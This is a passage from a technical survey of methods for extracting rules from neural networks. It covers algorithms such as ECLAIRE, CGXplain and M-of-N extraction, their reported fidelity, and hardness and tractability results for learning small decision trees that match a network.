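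In practice, a smaller region can still help, because more of the network's units behave the same way throughout it. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes work by Serra and colleagues that uses an optimization solver to find "stable" units in ReLU networks. A program can delete a unit that is inactive on every allowed input. It can also fold a unit that is always active into the next layer, because that unit is linear. Neither change affects any prediction. In the thermometer network, the unit that computes ReLU(y − x) is inactive whenever x is at least y, so the network needs only one hidden unit on that half of the domain. EC-DT splits on every unit, so if 15 of 30 hidden units were stable, the number of possible activation patterns would fall from about a billion to 32,768, and the rules would still be exact throughout the region.

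In the kind of hybrid model that the survey describes, a rule list decides the cases inside a chosen region, and a black-box model decides the rest. The share of cases that the rules decide is called the model's transparency. Fidelity doesn't matter inside the region, because the rules make the decisions there rather than imitate another model. An auditor can prove statements about those cases from the rules alone but learns nothing about the others. Using a hybrid model requires the lender to change its system, so it doesn't help with a network already in use.

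### Rules that can be wrong

If the rules are allowed to be wrong on some inputs, one can extract them quickly by training an ordinary decision tree on the network's answers. Methods that also use the hidden layers took longer to become practical.

Earlier methods for deep networks, such as DeepRED and REM-D, extracted rules for each layer in terms of the layer below, then substituted these rules into one another. This can take exponential time. If a rule has three conditions and each condition expands into ten rules about the layer below, combining them gives 1,000 rules, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

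Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with an algorithm called ECLAIRE:

1. Run the network on the training examples and record its hidden activations and its answers.
2. For each hidden layer, learn rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations.
3. For each of these rules, learn new rules that predict from the original inputs whether all its conditions hold.
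4. Combine the new rules from every layer and let those that apply to an input vote on its class.

Step 3 treats the conditions of a rule as a unit, so there is nothing to multiply out. With the tree-learning program C5.0, the running time is O(dN³m) for d hidden layers, N examples and at most m units per layer. The time is polynomial because each step only fits rules to examples, without having to prove that the rules match the network on other inputs.

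Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXplain*, aim for shorter rule sets. They start with rules learned only from the network's inputs and outputs. For each hidden layer, they then learn rules that predict where the current rule set disagrees with the network. They translate these new rules into conditions on the inputs and keep only those that raise fidelity. They replace C5.0 with column generation, an optimization method that searches a huge pool of possible rules without listing them all and penalizes long rule sets.

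The table shows average fidelity on test data and, in brackets, the average number of rules. The baseline is C5.0 trained on the network's predictions. Hemker and colleagues did not test on the last two tasks.

| Task | C5.0 | ECLAIRE | CGXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 53.0% (1) | 91.4% (87) | 92.4% (3.6) |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93.0% (22) | 94.7% (48) | 94.7% (5.9) |
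| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.3% (13) | 89.4% (30) | 89.6% (6.8) |
| Gamma-ray detection | 85.4% (58) | 87.4% (396) | 91.5% (7.4) |
| Particle detection | 94.1% (151) | 94.6% (1,485) | – |
| Letter recognition | 60.3% (468) | 55.7% (1,219) | – |

The gains over the baseline are small except on XOR and gamma rays. The gains on tumour type may mean little, because 91.3% of the patients have the same type. A rule that always names that type would be more accurate than ECLAIRE's rules, which were right for 88.9%. On letter recognition, which has 26 classes, ECLAIRE did worse than the baseline until the researchers let it use the original inputs as an additional layer, which raised its fidelity to 64.7%.

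The XOR result reflects a weakness in the tree-learning program, C5.0, rather than in black-box access to the network, so it is not strong evidence for using hidden layers. The data have ten features, and the label is 1 if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. C5.0 chooses one test at a time, and no single test is informative here, so it produced a rule that always gives the same answer. The black-box version of CGXplain, which ignores the hidden layers, also reached 92.4%, and using the hidden layers did not improve that result.

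Hemker and colleagues also tested CGXplain on FICO, a dataset of home-loan applicants, where its fidelity was 92.4%. They list ECLAIRE's fidelity on FICO as 66.5% and its accuracy as 84.9%, but these two figures are probably swapped. FICO is the same dataset as HELOC, on which none of the rule-based models that Benamira and colleagues compared was more than 73.3% accurate. If the figures are swapped, ECLAIRE's fidelity was 84.9%, and CGXplain's advantage was 7.5 percentage points rather than 25.9.

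How much fidelity does each extra condition buy? Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, measured this trade-off for M-of-N rules that describe single units inside image networks. For each unit, they sort the inputs by the size of their weights and try every M-of-N rule on the first N inputs, for each N. This takes about n² attempts for n inputs, whereas trying every subset would take exponential time. They then choose the rule that minimizes

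error + β × complexity,

where complexity is the logarithm of the rule's length when written as a DNF, scaled so that the longest possible rule scores 1. A higher β favours shorter rules.

For one unit in the first layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing, the results were:

| Rule | Conditions when written as a DNF | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 2.5% |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 4.3% |
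| 1-of-1 | 1 | 13% |

The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but its other results suggest that these are fractions rather than percentages. Reducing the inputs from 13 to four raised the error by less than two percentage points, and reducing them from four to one raised it by almost nine.

The trade-off varied between layers. In the final layer of a network for handwritten digits, a small complexity penalty shortened the rules from roughly 10²⁷ conditions in DNF to about 200, while accuracy in predicting the units' outputs fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%. In the layer before it, even the most accurate rules had a higher error, and allowing more complex rules did not eliminate it. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suspect that many inputs to that layer matter little individually but matter together, though they note that a more thorough search might find better rules. In another network,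 whose first three layers had learned to compress images without labels, the final layer had no accurate rules of any length.

The researchers measured these errors separately for each layer, feeding each rule the network's true activations. Errors would accumulate in a chain of such rules from input to output. High accuracy in the final layer is also easier to reach than it seems. If each rule separates one of ten digits from the rest, a rule that always answers "no" is right about 90% of the time.

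Some of the highest fidelity figures from 2025 and 2026, such as FidexGlo's 99.4% on breast cancer and AXSGC's 99.9% on PubMed, depend on running the network alongside the rules.

*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends rule extraction to ResNet, a large image network. Its method, NeuroLogic, finds the hidden units that contribute most to each class, sets a threshold for each unit, and learns rules about which units exceed their thresholds. To put these rules into words, it looks for parts of an image whose removal takes a unit below its threshold, and a person names what those parts show. One resulting rule recognizes a dog by its nose, legs and ears. Even if the threshold rule matched the network perfectly, the rule in words might not, because an image can show a dog's ears without activating the unit that the person labelled "ears".

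### When approximation is hard too

None of these methods is guaranteed to find good approximate rules whenever they exist. Whether a fast method can guarantee this depends on how the inputs are distributed.

Suppose some decision tree of size s matches the network exactly. The extractor has to find a tree of size s that disagrees with the network with probability at most ε on an input drawn from a distribution D. It can query the network on any input and draw random examples from D. Learning theorists call this proper learning, because the answer has to come from the same class as the target.

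If D is uniform, so that every input is equally likely, the task is almost easy. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time*, give an algorithm that runs in time of about

n² · (s/ε)^O(log((log s)/ε))

for n yes-or-no inputs. If s is polynomial in n and ε is fixed, this is n^O(log log n). The exponent grows extremely slowly, since log log n is 3 for 256 inputs and only 5 for four billion.

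The algorithm relies on the influence of an input, which is the probability that the output changes when that input gets a new random value. Each input of the loan neuron has an influence of 1/4, because that input decides the outcome when the other two conditions disagree, which happens half the time, and a new random value differs from the old one half the time.

At each node, Blanc and colleagues consider every input whose influence is above some threshold τ. Always testing the most influential input would be simpler, but for some functions it produces a tree far larger than necessary. They prove that pruning any tree of size s until every remaining test has influence at least τ at its node adds at most τ log s to the disagreement rate. At most (log s)/τ inputs can be that influential. For a tree with 1,024 leaves and an allowed error of 10%, τ is 0.01, so the algorithm considers at most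 1,000 inputs at each node, even if the network has ten million.

The algorithm also works if no tree of size s matches the network. The tree it returns then has a disagreement rate at most ε higher than that of the best tree of that size. This guarantee is of little use if the best small tree is itself inaccurate. For the parity of 21 inputs, a leaf is right only half the time unless the path to it tests all 21. A tree with 1,000 leaves therefore has a fidelity of at most about 50.02%, so allowing a few errors does not make a short description possible.

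Real inputs are rarely uniform, and other distributions can make the task hard. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) proves that for some constant ε, no polynomial-time algorithm can do the task for every distribution unless SAT has a fast randomized algorithm. The result holds even if the extractor has a complete description of the network's function and the distribution, so giving it the weights doesn't help in general.

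| | Blanc and colleagues | Koch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of inputs | uniform | any |
| Size of the tree | at most s | at most s |
| Allowed disagreement | ε more than the best tree | a fixed constant ε |
| Access to the function | queries | queries, or even a full description |
| Difficulty | almost polynomial | NP-hard |

The proof uses vertex covers, which are sets of vertices that include at least one end of every edge in a graph. Finding the smallest vertex cover is NP-hard. For a graph with n vertices, Koch and colleagues define a function with one yes-or-no input per vertex. The function outputs 1 if the inputs set to 1 correspond to exactly the two ends of some edge, and 0 otherwise.

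Suppose a graph has four vertices in a row, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. When every input is 0, a decision tree follows some path and outputs 0. If that path tested only vertex 2, the input that marks vertices 3 and 4 would follow the same path and get a 0, although the correct answer is 1. The path must therefore test at least one end of every edge, so the vertices on it form a vertex cover. A graph that needs a large cover therefore needs a larger tree. The full proof uses a function with many additional copies of the inputs, so that this difference dominates the size of the whole tree.

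For the same function, the difficulty of achieving high fidelity depends heavily on the input distribution. With 30 vertices there are at most 435 edges, so at most 435 of about a billion inputs give output 1. Under the uniform distribution, a tree that always outputs 0 therefore has almost perfect fidelity without using a vertex cover. Suppose instead that the input is all zeros half the time and marks a random edge the other half. If a tree disagrees with the function on at most a share ε of these inputs, for ε below 1/2, the vertices it tests on its all-zeros path must cover at least a share 1 − 2ε of the edges. Koch and colleagues prove that finding small sets that cover nearly all edges is hard too, and they build their distribution so that it also forces the rest of the tree to be large.

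A lender's applicants are not uniformly distributed, since income and savings tend to go together, and they are not constructed to encode a graph problem. The two theorems therefore leave open how hard the task is for realistic data. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives an algorithm that checks the uniformity assumption. It either reports that the examples don't look uniform or returns a tree with a guarantee like that of Blanc and colleagues. The check raises the running time to (n/ε)^O(log(s/ε)), and on real applicants the algorithm would probably report that they are not uniform. Even for uniform inputs, no fully polynomial algorithm was known in 2022, when Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked for one in *Open Problem*.

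Another option is to accept a larger tree. An algorithm that Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler published in 1989 works for every distribution and needs only random examples. It takes time n^O(log s), but its tree can also have that many nodes, which may be far too many to read. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) shows that the problem remains NP-hard even if the tree can be larger than necessary by any constant factor. If the inputs are uniform and the answer doesn't have to be a tree, there is a polynomial-time algorithm, but it returns a weighted sum of parities, which few people would find easier to read than the network.

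Some stronger lower bounds have lost their support. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022), in *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, relied on a randomized version of the exponential time hypothesis, which the October 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT refuted. In 2023 they also argued that even subexponential algorithms were unlikely, assuming that SAT takes exponential time. The 3-SAT algorithms also weaken this argument. The NP-hardness result doesn't need either assumption.

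### Structure in the network and in the data

A theorem about every function also covers functions that no training process would produce. Additional assumptions about trained networks can exclude these functions. Enric Boix-Adserà makes such assumptions in *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024), where distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that approximates it.

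He assumes that the network implicitly computes a small decision tree. He also assumes that, for each node of the tree, some weighted sum of the hidden activations, with weights that are not too large, indicates whether an input reaches that node. This second assumption is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations.

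An extractor can then build the tree's paths one condition at a time. It extends a path it has already found, such as "income", to a longer one, such as "income and no savings", and checks whether a weighted sum of the activations can predict which inputs satisfy the longer path. If not, it drops the longer path and all its extensions. Without the activations, it might have to consider 3ⁿ paths, because each of the n inputs can be required to be 1, required to be 0 or left out.

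The remaining guarantee is low disagreement on a given distribution, and it holds only for networks that satisfy the hypothesis. An auditor can use the extracted tree without believing the hypothesis, because a test on fresh examples gives the usual statistical bound on the tree's disagreement rate, however the extractor found the tree. The hypothesis matters for whether the extractor's search succeeds.

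Structure in the data can help with a different task, finding the smallest rules that match the network on a list of examples. In *A General Theoretical Framework for Learning Smallest Interpretable Models* (2025), Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues study this task for decision trees, rule sets, rule lists and binary decision diagrams. The task is NP-hard, but they show that it is fixed-parameter tractable in the size s of the rules and δ, the largest number of features in which two examples with different labels differ. This means that the exponential part of the running time depends only on s and δ, not on the number of examples or features.

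The algorithm starts with an empty model and looks for an example that the model gets wrong. The corrected model must separate this example from another one with the opposite label. The two differ in at most δ features, so the model must use at least one of those, and the algorithm tries each in turn. Each step makes the model larger, so the search stops after at most s steps. There are at most δ options per step for rule sets and at most δ(s + 1) for decision trees. With δ = 5 and s = 6, this gives at most 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations for rule sets and 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, for trees, even if the data have thousands of features.

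Both parameters are necessary. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that if only the size is small, the problem is W[2]-hard, which is strong evidence that it is not fixed-parameter tractable. For rule sets and rule lists, they also show that limiting the number of rules or the length of each rule, instead of the total size, leaves the problem NP-hard even when δ is 2.

The result is exact only on the listed examples, but its small size gives some assurance about other inputs. There are fewer than (8n)^s decision trees with s leaves and n yes-or-no features, so none of them is likely to match the network on many random examples by luck. With 100 features and ten leaves, a tree that matches the network on about 7,000 random examples has a disagreement rate of at most 1%, with 95% confidence. If the rules were chosen before the examples were seen, 300 examples would be enough.

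The method does not speed up extraction with perfect fidelity, because δ is large when the list contains every possible input. If the network's answer is not constant, there are two inputs that differ in a single feature and get different answers. The input that is the opposite of the first in every feature must get a different answer from at least one of these two, and it differs from each of them in at least n − 1 features. So δ is at least n − 1, and the running time is again exponential in the size of the rules, with a base that grows with the number of features. Adding random inputs to the training data, as some extraction methods do, also makes δ large, since two random inputs typically differ in about half their features.
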